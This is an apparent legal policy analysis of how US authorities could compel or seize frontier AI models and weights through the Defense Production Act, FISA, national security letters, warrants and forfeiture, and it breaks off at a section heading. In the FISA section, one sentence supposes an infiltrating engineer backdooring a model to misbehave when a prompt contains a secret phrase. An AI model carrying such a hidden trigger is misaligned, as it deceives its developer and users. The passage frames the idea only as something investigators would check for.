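The Commerce Department runs the priority rating system for industrial products under 15 C.F.R. part 700 and lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, rate their own orders for approved programs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires a rated order to carry a priority rating, a code for the program it supports, a specific delivery date ("immediately" doesn't count), an authorized signature and a statement that the company has to follow the regulation. An order rated DO goes ahead of ordinary commercial work, and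 one rated DX, the only other rating, goes ahead of both DO orders and ordinary work.

The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give reasons if it refuses. Orders for emergency preparedness can set shorter deadlines, as short as six hours if a disaster has already happened or twelve if one is imminent.

A company that can't deliver by the date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. Existing commercial commitments are no excuse. Section 700.13(c) also allows a company to refuse on several other grounds, as long as it treats its customers alike. Three of them might help an AI developer:

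- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in that period.

These grounds all apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce can remove them for a particular order without rewriting the regulation. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself doesn't allow the order. The company could also ask Commerce for an exception because of undue hardship, but it would have to comply while the request was pending unless Commerce agreed otherwise.

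Willfully disobeying Title I carries the same criminal penalties as defying section 705. In both cases the government can also seek an injunction, which is probably the greater threat to a large company.

Section 707 of the Act protects a company that complies with an order from liability for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly from compliance", even if a court later finds the order invalid. Commercial customers could not successfully sue a developer for delaying their service to fill a Pentagon order, for example. But the section does not make the government cover the company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under government orders sought reimbursement for their settlement with veterans, and the Supreme Court held that section 707 gave them immunity from liability but no right to reimbursement. A developer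 whose model leaked from a government building would likewise struggle to get compensation under section 707.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Anthropic's restrictions conflicted with that language.

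Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that the government could otherwise invoke the DPA to compel the company to provide its technology on those terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then dropped the DPA threat and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon chose the Friday deadline itself. Under the regulation, Anthropic would have had until March 17 to accept or reject an ordinary DO order issued at the Tuesday meeting, or until March 10 for a DX order. Officials issued no order, so no court considered what Title I allows, and the precise demand remained unclear. Two days before the deadline, Rozenshtein wrote that the Pentagon most likely wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, but that it might go further and demand a retrained one.

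### Whether a company must supply what it does not sell

Much of the legal argument depends on whether Title I covers only products a company already supplies. If it does, the government can change when a company delivers, and perhaps on what terms, but it can't order something new.

Baker favors the narrow reading. He notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can require companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make, but he doesn't think the Act's text goes that far. If Congress had intended this, he argues, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation partly supports his reading because, by default, it lets companies refuse orders for items they don't supply.

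The agencies' best textual argument is that the statute's test is whether a company is "capable" of performing a contract, not whether it has performed similar ones before. A car factory may be capable of making ventilators without ever having sold one. Commerce also created the default right to refuse in its own rule and reserved the power to override it. That suggests Commerce thought the statute allowed such orders, though an agency's view of its own power is not strong evidence.

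The statute's wording provides another argument for Baker's side. It authorizes compelled acceptance of orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority", so acceptance is a means of putting defense orders ahead of others. A company that has never sold the product has no other orders for it. The government can reply that a new product still competes with the company's other work for staff and equipment, which is true of ventilators but much less true of a file of model weights.

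Rozenshtein does not fully endorse either reading. He accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion, but thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. The major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes, supports the same conclusion. The practical question for each kind of demand is therefore whether the government wants an existing product on new terms or a new product.

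### Faster access to a hosted model

The Pentagon might want a developer with limited computing capacity to answer its requests before those of commercial customers. It would be demanding an existing service on existing terms, and Rozenshtein regards the government's power to do so as well established.

The developer would have to delay or reduce its commercial work if it could not serve everyone. If it rented chips from a cloud company, it would also have to place a rated order with that company for any extra capacity it needed, since the Code of Federal Regulations requires each supplier to pass the rating down the chain. The Pentagon could not demand more capacity than it needed, or demand it earlier than necessary.

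A rated order of this kind leaves the weights where they are, and the developer's usage rules still apply by default. The regulation bars a company from giving rated orders worse prices or terms than comparable commercial orders, but it doesn't entitle the government to better ones.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The government would argue that removing a contractual restriction does not change the product, because the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

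Under the priority power, the developer could also rely on its right to refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But a company that had waived its usage policy for one agency would struggle to present it as a regular term to another. Commerce could also override the refusal, and the developer would then have to argue from the statute itself.

The government might have a stronger case under the allocation power, which the President can use "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary. He could use it to give the Pentagon access to Claude on the condition that Anthropic's restrictions don't apply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 study of AI oversight powers, said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

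A developer could still object that allocation normally divides a limited supply among users, and that the conditions are meant to control what those users do with their share. Reading the same words as a power to cancel the seller's contract terms reverses their usual effect. The objection is reasonable, but to accept it a court would have to narrow very broad wording, and judges may be reluctant to do that in a dispute over military supplies.

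How the developer enforces its restrictions also matters. Some exist only in the contract, while others may depend on filters outside the model that check requests and responses. Switching off a filter takes some engineering but does not change the weights, so the government would presumably call the unfiltered model a different configuration of the same product. The developer's answer would be weaker if it already ran the model without filters for its own testing, because it could hardly claim to be unable to do so. It could still say that it had never sold the model that way.

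### A retrained model

If the model refuses a request because of its training, changing the contract won't help. The government would need the developer to retrain the model, and Rozenshtein considers the result much more like a new product. Under Baker's reading of Title I, the government could not demand the retrained model.

The government could return to its argument that retraining is a "service" under the Act's definition, and add that AI developers are plainly capable of it because they retrain their models all the time. But the definition doesn't establish that a company must perform every service it covers, and a company that retrains models for its own releases may never have sold custom retraining.

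The closest comparison is the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, although those cases relied on a different statute, which gives no express power to compel production. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question if courts treat a developer's training choices as editorial judgments.

Retraining a model also takes skilled engineers, and Title I gives the government no power over their employment contracts. If they resigned rather than remove safeguards they thought necessary, the company might truthfully report that it could no longer do the work. Otherwise, technical difficulty would mostly delay compliance, since the company would have to offer the earliest date it could meet.

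### Delivery of the weights

With a copy of the weights, the Pentagon would not need the developer to lift restrictions or retrain the model. But public debate in February 2026 focused on usage restrictions and retraining, and no court has decided whether Title I covers delivery of the weights. The arguments here are inferences from the text of the statute and the regulation.

The weights already exist, so the government can argue that it isn't asking the developer to make anything. Copying a file is easy, so the developer is certainly "capable" of performing the contract. If weights are "materials", as the Act's broad definition probably allows, the President can allocate them on conditions he chooses, including delivery to a government building.

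The developer's best argument is that model weights can exist without being a product. A developer that offers only hosted access has never supplied its weights to customers, so it could refuse the order as one for an item it doesn't supply. The ground for refusing orders for items a company makes for its own use fits even better, since the developer makes the weights and runs them itself to provide a service.

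That defense depends on what the developer has sold in the past two years. OpenAI, for example, agreed to let its o3 model run on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. If an arrangement like that counted as a sale of the weights, the regulation could require the developer to accept rated orders for a similar quantity. The developer would argue that it had only licensed an installation, perhaps without any right to copy the file, and that an unrestricted copy is a different item. This argument is good only if the earlier contract limited copying, so developers that want to keep the defense have a reason to put those limits in writing.

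The statute's priority language also fits an order for model weights poorly. Delivering a copy takes a few hours and displaces no other customer's order, so the government's order would have hardly anything to take priority over. The allocation language fits poorly too, because there is no shortage of copies to divide. Computing capacity to run the model is scarce, but the government can already get that through hosted access. Section 4511(a) does not explicitly require a shortage, though, so this argument rests on the ordinary meaning of "allocate" and is not a clear statutory bar.

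Commerce's regulation adds a policy that officials should use allocation only when priority orders can't meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. A developer would argue that the Pentagon must therefore try hosted access first. The Pentagon could answer that hosted access won't work on networks with no outside connection. That would justify putting a working model on a government network, but not giving the government the right to copy and retrain the file.

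Price would also be a problem. A rated order is still a contract, so the government has to pay. The regulation judges whether a price is fair by looking at comparable commercial orders, but there may be none for frontier weights. A permanent copy replaces years of future hosted access, and a leak of that copy could destroy the model's value, so the government and the developer might disagree by billions of dollars.

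Based on the statute's text alone, an order to supply the weights looks harder to defend than an order to supply the same hosted model without restrictions, but easier to defend than an order to retrain it. If the developer had already supplied copies on similar terms, the government would probably have the stronger case. If the developer had sold only hosted access, the government would need both the agencies' broad reading of Title I and an order from Commerce overriding the usual grounds for refusal.

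Title I would be a poor way to get exclusive control of a model, because it has no provision for transferring ownership or destroying the supplier's remaining copies. The government might try to approximate exclusive control by allocating the model's whole supply to the Pentagon. If weights are materials, that allocation would control their distribution in the civilian market, so the President would have to make the "scarce and critical" finding. Officials could try to avoid the finding by calling the model a service, but then they would struggle to explain why Title I lets them take a copy.

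Bullock expected that a company facing a DPA order would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. That works for hosted access, because the company can restore its restrictions if it wins. But a court can't reliably recall a copy of the weights, so a company ordered to hand them over would need the restraining order before the delivery date.

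### Whether Title I is still in force

Title I expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The most recent lapse began on September 30, 2025, and ended in November, when Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026. A defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

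Section 2004 of a temporary government funding law, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), then replaced the September expiration date with December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the law on September 2, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported, so this time there was no gap. Title I will lapse again after December 11 unless Congress acts. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another round of short extensions among the likely outcomes for the laws that expire that day.

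If the DPA lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts under it, but existing ones would continue. Haynes Boone also found it arguable that agencies could keep placing rated orders under framework contracts signed before the lapse. An agency with such a contract for hosted access might therefore keep its priority, but it could hardly use the contract to obtain weights the contract didn't cover. The liability protection in section 707 does not expire. Military orders also have a legal basis in the Selective Service Act, which does not depend on the DPA's renewal.

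House bill H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and restrict the use of Title I. At present, the President needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Under the bill, he could use the priority power only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

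If the bill had been law in February, Hegseth would have had to connect the order to a declared emergency rather than rely on the military's general need for AI. The President could meet this requirement by declaring a national emergency about AI. But the declaration would be public, and a developer could ask a court whether an order for its weights addressed the emergency the President had described.

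## Why FISA orders and national security letters fit model weights poorly

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the 1978 law on surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Congress wrote it, and the laws authorizing the FBI's national security letters, to collect information about foreign powers and the people who work for them. These powers therefore fit a spy's stolen copy of the weights much better than the developer's own copy. Their secrecy might still attract officials who wanted a copy of a model without publicity. FISA orders are normally secret, as are most national security letters, whereas a company that receives a Defense Production Act order can usually talk about it and fight it in open court.

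### Surveillance and search orders

Title I of FISA covers electronic surveillance, such as wiretaps, and Title III covers physical searches. The government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side. The Chief Justice picks the court's 11 judges from the federal district courts. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). For a search, the judge must also find probable cause that the target owns, uses or possesses the property, or is about to, or that the property is in transit to or from the target.

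An ordinary US developer does not meet FISA's foreign-agent test. A company incorporated in the United States is a "US person" under FISA, and a US person generally counts as a foreign agent only by knowingly helping a foreign power with activities such as spying, sabotage or terrorism. Building a dangerous model or refusing the Pentagon's contract terms does not qualify.

If the target qualified, however, a FISA physical search order could cover weights even though they are digital. The U.S. Code (2023) defines a physical search to include an intrusion intended to result in the "seizure, reproduction, inspection, or alteration of information", and copying a weights file is reproduction. Under 50 U.S.C. 1824, the order must specify the type of information that agents may take or copy, so they couldn't use an order for a suspect's messages to obtain model weights.

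A significant purpose of the search must also be to obtain foreign intelligence. The definition in 50 U.S.C. 1801 covers information about threats such as foreign attacks and spying, and information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory" that relates to national defense or foreign affairs. The weights of an American model might help defend the country, but that doesn't make them information about a foreign power.

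Under 50 U.S.C. 1822, the Attorney General can approve a search without a court order only if it targets property that a foreign power exclusively uses or openly and exclusively controls. There must also be no substantial likelihood that the search will involve a US person's information or property. That condition might rule out even a search for stolen American weights in a foreign government's office, though the FBI could still ask the FISA court for an order.

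### A stolen copy or an infiltrated developer

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer steals a model's weights and keeps them on a server in a rented apartment in Virginia. The officer is a foreign agent and possesses the server, and the theft is a clandestine intelligence activity. The FBI could seize the server or copy its contents under Title III. If it was already monitoring the officer's internet connection under Title I, it might also capture the weights as the officer sent them abroad.

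The government would then have custody of a US developer's weights without having demanded anything from the developer. FISA requires procedures that limit how agencies keep and share private information about US persons, which should include a company's trade secrets. Those procedures would probably let the FBI keep the weights as evidence of the theft, but they seem much less likely to let another agency run the model for its own work.

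The case is more difficult if a foreign power has infiltrated the developer. According to USLegal's *Agent of a Foreign Power Law and Legal Definition*, a foreigner who acts in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power counts as its agent. If one of the developer's engineers fits that description, the government could argue that the company's servers are property the agent "uses", because the engineer logs in to them every day. A court could then approve a search of those servers even though the developer was innocent.

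The best argument for using FISA to reach a developer's own weights is probably that one of its engineers is spying for a foreign power, but this would usually justify taking much less than a full copy. The engineer's laptop, messages and access logs would show what he did. Investigators would need the weights mainly if they suspected he had tampered with the model, for example by training it to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Even then, they could examine the model on the developer's machines, and a developer that had just discovered a spy would have good reason to help.

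A company that a foreign government directed and controlled would be a foreign power under FISA, and its weights would be easier to reach. This definition covers a front company but not a developer with a few foreign investors.

### Business records and "physical storage"

FISA also lets the FBI demand business records, but this power shrank on March 15, 2020, when the broad version that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks expired for most new investigations. The current version, 50 U.S.C. 1862, covers only common carriers such as airlines, places of public accommodation such as hotels, vehicle rental companies and physical storage facilities. An FBI official must give a judge specific facts that provide reason to believe the records pertain to a foreign power or its agent. The business must comply and may reveal the demand only to staff who need to know in order to comply.

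An AI developer is none of these, but a data center might count as physical storage. The statute defines a physical storage facility as a business that provides "space for the storage of goods or materials", or related services, to the public or any segment of it. The answer depends on what the data center sells:

- A colocation company rents out space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Servers are goods, so this company plausibly qualifies.
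- A cloud company rents out the use of its own machines and stores data on them. Data is hard to describe as "goods or materials" in a law that otherwise covers buses, hotels and rental cars.
- A developer that runs a data center only for its own models doesn't provide storage space to the public at all.

Even the colocation company would have to release only "records in its possession". If the FBI served such an order on a self-storage company, it would get the rental agreement and gate log, not the customer's furniture. Likewise, the colocation company might have to hand over a contract, invoices and a visitor list, but not the files on a customer's servers, which it often can't read.

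The old version of FISA's business-records provision reaches further where it still applies. According to ODNI, the FBI can keep using it for investigations that began before March 15, 2020, and for offenses that began or occurred before then. It covers "any tangible thing" relevant to certain foreign-intelligence investigations, and orders under it can be served on any kind of business. If the FBI had been investigating a foreign intelligence service's theft of American technology since 2018, it might argue that a new model's weights were relevant because the service was trying to steal them.

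That argument has several weaknesses. A file of numbers is an awkward fit for the term "tangible thing", although agencies have used the provision for electronic records. The old text also covered only things that a grand jury subpoena or a similar court order could obtain, so it gave the FBI more secrecy but no access to new kinds of property. Investigators can also usually study an attempted theft of weights without having a copy of them. The FBI now seldom uses the power. ODNI counted three business-records orders in 2025 and identified none under the narrower version.

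### Section 702 and foreign users

Under Section 702 of FISA, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. If the surveillance court approves it, the agencies can collect for up to a year without a judge approving each target. The Director's office estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

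Every target under Section 702 of FISA must be a non-US person whom officials reasonably believe to be outside the United States, so a US developer can't be a target. Officials also can't target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for targeting someone in the United States.

FISA probably fits foreigners' conversations with an American model better than it fits the model's weights. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public among those that must assist with collection. A developer that lets the public use its model online probably fits that description. If a target in another country asked the model for help with a cyberattack, the government could probably obtain the conversation, but it would learn only what the target typed and what the model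 answered.

Section 702 might also reach some foreign-owned weights. If a foreign AI company stored its model with an American cloud provider, the weights could be among a legitimate target's stored data. A foreign customer who fine-tuned a US developer's model might have stored only a small set of adjustments, which are of little use without the original weights.

### The wider definition of a provider, and the duty to assist

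Section 702 lets the government collect only from, or with the help of, an "electronic communication service provider". The term originally covered phone companies, email services, cloud companies and other communication providers with access to communications. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, except for hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The change followed rulings by the surveillance court and its appeals court that an unnamed company fell outside the old definition. Press reports identified it as a data center operator.

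The new wording is very broad and probably covers colocation companies. It may even cover a developer that has no public chat service but sells another service from servers that could store messages. However, the definition determines who must help the government, not what the government may collect.

The duty to help is also broad. Under 50 U.S.C. 1881a, the government can direct a provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The help must be necessary for collecting foreign intelligence from approved targets, although "all information" might include weights if read in isolation. To collect a target's conversations with a model, the government might need account identifiers, stored logs or an engineer's time, but it wouldn't need the model's weights.

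The government wouldn't need a frontier model to acquire messages, though officials could argue that one would help them translate and sort the messages afterward, since they collect far more than analysts can read. The case for needing the model would be stronger if a developer stored parts of a conversation in a numerical form that only its own model could interpret. Even then, the developer could decode the material itself and deliver the text.

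A provider can ask the surveillance court to cancel or narrow a directive, but it might have to litigate in secret. Yahoo challenged directives under a predecessor of section 702 in 2007 and lost in 2008, and the public didn't learn the company's name until 2013. A developer resisting a demand for weights would have a much better argument than Yahoo did, because the directives to Yahoo sought its users' communications, which the law covered.

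### Whether section 702 is still in force

The 2024 law set section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026, but the section remained in force until June 12. The House voted 235–191 on April 29 to renew it until 2029, but a Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47–52 on June 5, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at a temporary extension also failed.

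Collection has continued because the law allows it until the surveillance court's latest approval, granted in March 2026, expires in mid-March 2027. Companies still have to hand over material, as *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained on the day of the lapse, but some lawmakers worried that companies might stop doing so while they challenged the law in court. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, later testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

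The administration wants Congress to restore Section 702 before the end of the year. As of November 18, Congress had not settled whether to include it in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Neither side's terms for renewal would give the government the power to take model weights.

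### What national security letters can obtain

A national security letter (NSL) is easier to issue than any FISA order, since a senior FBI official can sign one without going to a judge. The official must certify that the records are relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The FBI could send one to a developer or its cloud provider even if neither is a suspect. But an NSL can demand only certain types of record, and weights don't fit any of the four commonly used types that ODNI lists.

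| Law | Who receives the letter | What the FBI can get | What it might learn in a case about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2709 | Phone, internet and other communications companies | Subscriber details, toll records and similar records of communications | Who holds an account from which someone tried to steal a model |
| 12 U.S.C. 3414 | Banks and other financial institutions | A customer's financial records | Who paid an employee suspected of selling weights |
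| 15 U.S.C. 1681u | Credit bureaus | A person's name, addresses, employers and the institutions where they have accounts | Where the suspect banks |
| 15 U.S.C. 1681v | Credit bureaus | A full credit report, for counterterrorism only | The debts of a suspect in a terrorist plot to use a model |

The FBI's best textual argument for obtaining weights with a national security letter is that Section 2709 mentions "electronic communication transactional records" without defining them. A cloud company's log of a developer moving a large file between data centers might be such a record. But the log would show the time and perhaps the size of the transfer, not the weights themselves. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also concluded in 2008 that the FBI could use the section to seek only a customer's name, address, length of service and toll billing records, or close online equivalents.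 Investigators would ordinarily need a warrant to get the contents of a cloud account.

### Gag orders and court review

The FBI can add a gag order to a national security letter only if a senior official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient can still tell a lawyer and any employees it needs to comply. Under rules that followed a 2015 law, the FBI reviews the gag order three years after the investigation opens and again when the investigation closes, and ends the order if the reasons for it no longer hold.

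Section 3511 of title 18 lets the recipient of a national security letter challenge both the demand and the gag in a federal district court. The court can cancel or narrow the demand if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". If the recipient tells the government it wants a court to review the gag, the government has 30 days to apply for an order keeping it in place. A federal appeals court in California upheld this system against a free speech challenge in 2017.

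A developer that received a letter demanding weights could therefore refuse on the ground that the statute doesn't cover them. Unlike defying a section 705 demand, refusing a letter carries no penalty unless the developer then disobeys a court order to comply.

The more likely danger is that a company gives the FBI more than it has to. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that some companies had sent the FBI information it hadn't requested in its national security letters (NSLs), and that agents had obtained phone records with "exigent letters" that had no basis in the NSL statutes. A frontier developer's lawyers would probably notice if the FBI requested its main product, but a junior employee at a cloud company might not look as closely at a demand for "all records" about an account.

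### Secret interpretations and the telephone-records program

Each of these conclusions depends on the ordinary meaning of the statutes, and the surveillance court has secretly adopted a surprising reading before. Starting in 2006, it ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency records of an enormous number of Americans' calls, including the numbers, times and durations, but not the content. The business-records provision then in force required the records to be "relevant" to an investigation. The court accepted the government's argument that the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few calls that mattered.

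The public learned of the program in June 2013, when former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order directed at Verizon. The surveillance court did not write a full opinion explaining its reading of the statute until that summer, seven years after its first order. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute had never authorized the program, and Congress banned bulk collection under it a month later.

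Officials might try something similar with weights, perhaps by reading "physical storage" to include cloud storage or by treating a model as "assistance" with surveillance. The 2020 expiry of the broad business-records power may also have removed a safeguard. PCLOB, the federal privacy board, had warned that the explicit ban on using that power to collect records in bulk would expire with it.

The telephone program is an imperfect precedent, however. The court stretched the law on how many records the government could collect, but these were plainly business records. To reach weights, it would have to stretch the law on what kind of thing the government could take. The telephone companies also had little reason to resist, and none had challenged an order by the time the program became public. A developer would have billions of dollars at stake and could take the case to the surveillance court's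 appeals court. But if officials served the order on a cloud company and forbade disclosure, the developer might never learn of it.

Congress has since made it harder to keep such rulings secret. The surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government's reading of the law, and under the 2024 law officials have 180 days to review significant rulings for public release. But *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* excerpts a WIRED report that the court criticized agencies in March 2026 for using search filters that bypassed the rules on looking up Americans' messages, and that the ruling remained secret after the 180-day deadline passed on September 13. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, accuses the government of breaking the law to hide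 its misconduct. A ruling that allowed the government to take weights could stay secret for at least as long, so the lack of a public order is only modest evidence that no secret one exists.

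## Warrants, subpoenas and seizure of weights as evidence

A criminal investigation requires only a suspected offense, not a foreign power or an emergency. The developer need not be the suspect, since a thief's copy of the weights and the developer's own copy can both be evidence. A developer can also sue a thief and ask the court to seize the stolen copy. A theft case is therefore a fairly likely way for the government to gain custody of a frontier model's weights, although officials would hold them as evidence rather than use them.

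| Instrument | Standard of proof | Who holds the copy | How to challenge it or get the copy back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant (Rule 41) | Probable cause, shown to a judge | The investigating agency, often the FBI | Motion for return of property; a defendant can also ask the court to exclude the evidence |
| Warrant to a cloud company (18 U.S.C. 2703) | Probable cause, shown to a judge | The agency, from a copy the cloud company makes | The cloud company can object at once; its customer may learn of the warrant much later |
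| Grand jury subpoena | Possible relevance to the investigation | Prosecutors and the agents who assist them | Motion to cancel or narrow it before complying |
| Forfeiture | Probable cause to seize; "more likely than not" to keep, plus a conviction in a criminal case | The government, as the new owner | A claim or petition by anyone with an interest in the property |
| Trade-secret seizure (18 U.S.C. 1836(b)(2)) | Likely success in the lawsuit, plus extraordinary circumstances | The court | Hearing within seven days; damages for a wrongful seizure |

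### Search warrants

A judge needs probable cause to issue a search warrant, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows warrants for evidence, stolen property or property used to commit a crime, and weights could be any of the three. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), which concerned a police search of a student newspaper for photographs, the Supreme Court allowed warrants to search the property of people who are not suspects. A judge could therefore approve a search of an innocent developer's servers.

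A warrant must describe what agents may take, and investigators of a weight theft would often struggle to explain why they need the developer's copy. They could usually identify the thief from access logs, as in a spying case. They could also show that the thief's file matches the original by comparing hashes, short numbers computed from each file's contents, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over the original. If the thief has retrained or compressed the model, the hashes won't match, because even a small change to the file changes the hash. An expert would then have to compare the two sets of weights, or the two models' outputs, but could do so at the developer's offices.

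Rule 41 lets agents seize or copy a whole storage device and search it later. The 14-day limit for carrying out a warrant applies only to the seizure or copying, so the search can go on for months. A developer can file a motion under Rule 41(g) to get its property back, but judges seldom grant one while the government still needs the material for a case.

### Warrants to a cloud company

If weights stored with a cloud company count as the contents of a communication, agents can use a warrant to require the company to hand over a copy. A judge can also forbid the company from telling its customer about the warrant. Since 2018 the law has covered data that a US provider stores abroad, so moving the weights to one of the provider's foreign data centers would not put them beyond a warrant's reach.

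The developer has some protection in practice. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should seek a business's data from the business itself if that won't compromise the investigation. If the developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys, the cloud company can't deliver them in readable form, although the chips usually need them unencrypted while the model is running.

### Grand jury subpoenas

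Prosecutors can issue a subpoena in a grand jury's name without a judge's approval. Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers "data" and "other objects", terms that fit weights better than those in section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a company objecting on relevance grounds must show there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. Companies can't refuse on grounds of self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right.

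The developer's best objection is that a demand for the full weights is "unreasonable or oppressive" when investigators could answer the same question with logs, a hash or supervised tests. If the judge disagrees, the developer usually has to defy the order and be held in contempt before it can appeal. It can still object publicly, because the grand jury secrecy rule doesn't bind subpoena recipients.

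### Forfeiture

Forfeiture makes the government the owner of property connected with a crime. If prosecutors forfeited a thief's drive, the developer could still claim the weights on it as an innocent owner. The forfeiture law for trade-secret crimes, 18 U.S.C. 2323, requires the court to order the property destroyed or otherwise lawfully disposed of, "unless otherwise requested by an agency of the United States". An agency could ask to keep a stolen model, and the developer would need to file its claim first.

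Prosecutors might also try to forfeit a developer's own weights, though none appears to have done so. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows forfeiture of personal property used to commit a violation. If a company deliberately used its model to break into other people's computers, the government could argue that the weights were such property. Winning would bring the government closer to exclusive control than any other power in the table. However, it would have to prove the crime, persuade a court that a file of numbers is "personal property" under the Act, and find every remaining copy.

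### Trade-secret seizure

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret ask a federal court to order the seizure of property without warning the other side. The owner must show that an ordinary court order wouldn't work because the other side would evade it, and that the other side would hide or destroy the material if warned. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the owner can't take part.

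The court must then keep the material secure. Until the hearing, it can't let anyone connect a seized drive to a network unless both sides consent, and anyone with an interest in the material can ask the court to have it encrypted. The government can't use this procedure to demand a developer's weights, since only the owner can start it and the executive branch doesn't keep the seized material. Courts rarely grant these seizures because an order to surrender the devices is usually enough.

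### Following one stolen copy

Suppose an engineer copies a 1.5-terabyte weights file to a personal drive and takes it home. The developer notices the transfer in its logs and calls the FBI, which seizes the drive under a warrant.

An examiner connects the drive through a write blocker, which prevents changes to the drive, and makes a forensic image (an exact copy of everything on it). The examiner then compares hashes of the drive and the image to confirm that they match. The drive goes into an evidence room, and analysts work from a second copy of the image in case they damage the first. The government now has three copies of the model, not counting backups. If prosecutors hire an outside expert to confirm what the file is, there may be a fourth copy on a machine at a university or consulting firm.

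The defense can also ask for a copy of the weights. Rule 16 lets a defendant inspect and copy data that the government took from him, so the engineer has a claim to the file he is accused of stealing. Prosecutors have to prove that the file was a trade secret, so the defense might want to test whether it works or whether it closely resembles a model that anyone can download.

The judge can restrict this access. Under 18 U.S.C. 1835, the court must take the steps needed to keep trade secrets confidential, and it can't order disclosure without first letting the owner explain under seal why the material should stay secret. Prosecutors can appeal a disclosure order immediately. The developer doesn't lose trade-secret protection by giving prosecutors information. A protective order might require the defense expert to work in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection.

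But section 1835 requires the judge to follow the ordinary rules of criminal procedure, so it doesn't let the judge withhold evidence that the defense needs. Congress has required child abuse images to stay in the custody of the government or the court as long as the defense can examine them there, but it has passed no such rule for trade secrets. A fifth copy of the weights might therefore go to a defense expert. Federal courts and agencies have had trouble protecting their own systems.

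The jury would have little use for the weights file. Prosecutors could present the matching hashes and call a witness to explain what the model does. The copies would still have to be kept after the trial because both sides may need them for an appeal or a retrial.

After the seizure, the developer could ask for the drive back, but it already has the weights and mainly wants the government to delete its copies. Rule 41 lets officers keep a copy of electronic information they seized, though a judge can attach conditions to a return. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld orders requiring the government to return electronic records it had taken beyond its warrant. That ruling is less helpful to a developer when the original seizure was lawful. A developer would do better to agree on deletion before it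 helps the FBI, while investigators still need its cooperation.

### Keeping copied drives after *Ganias*

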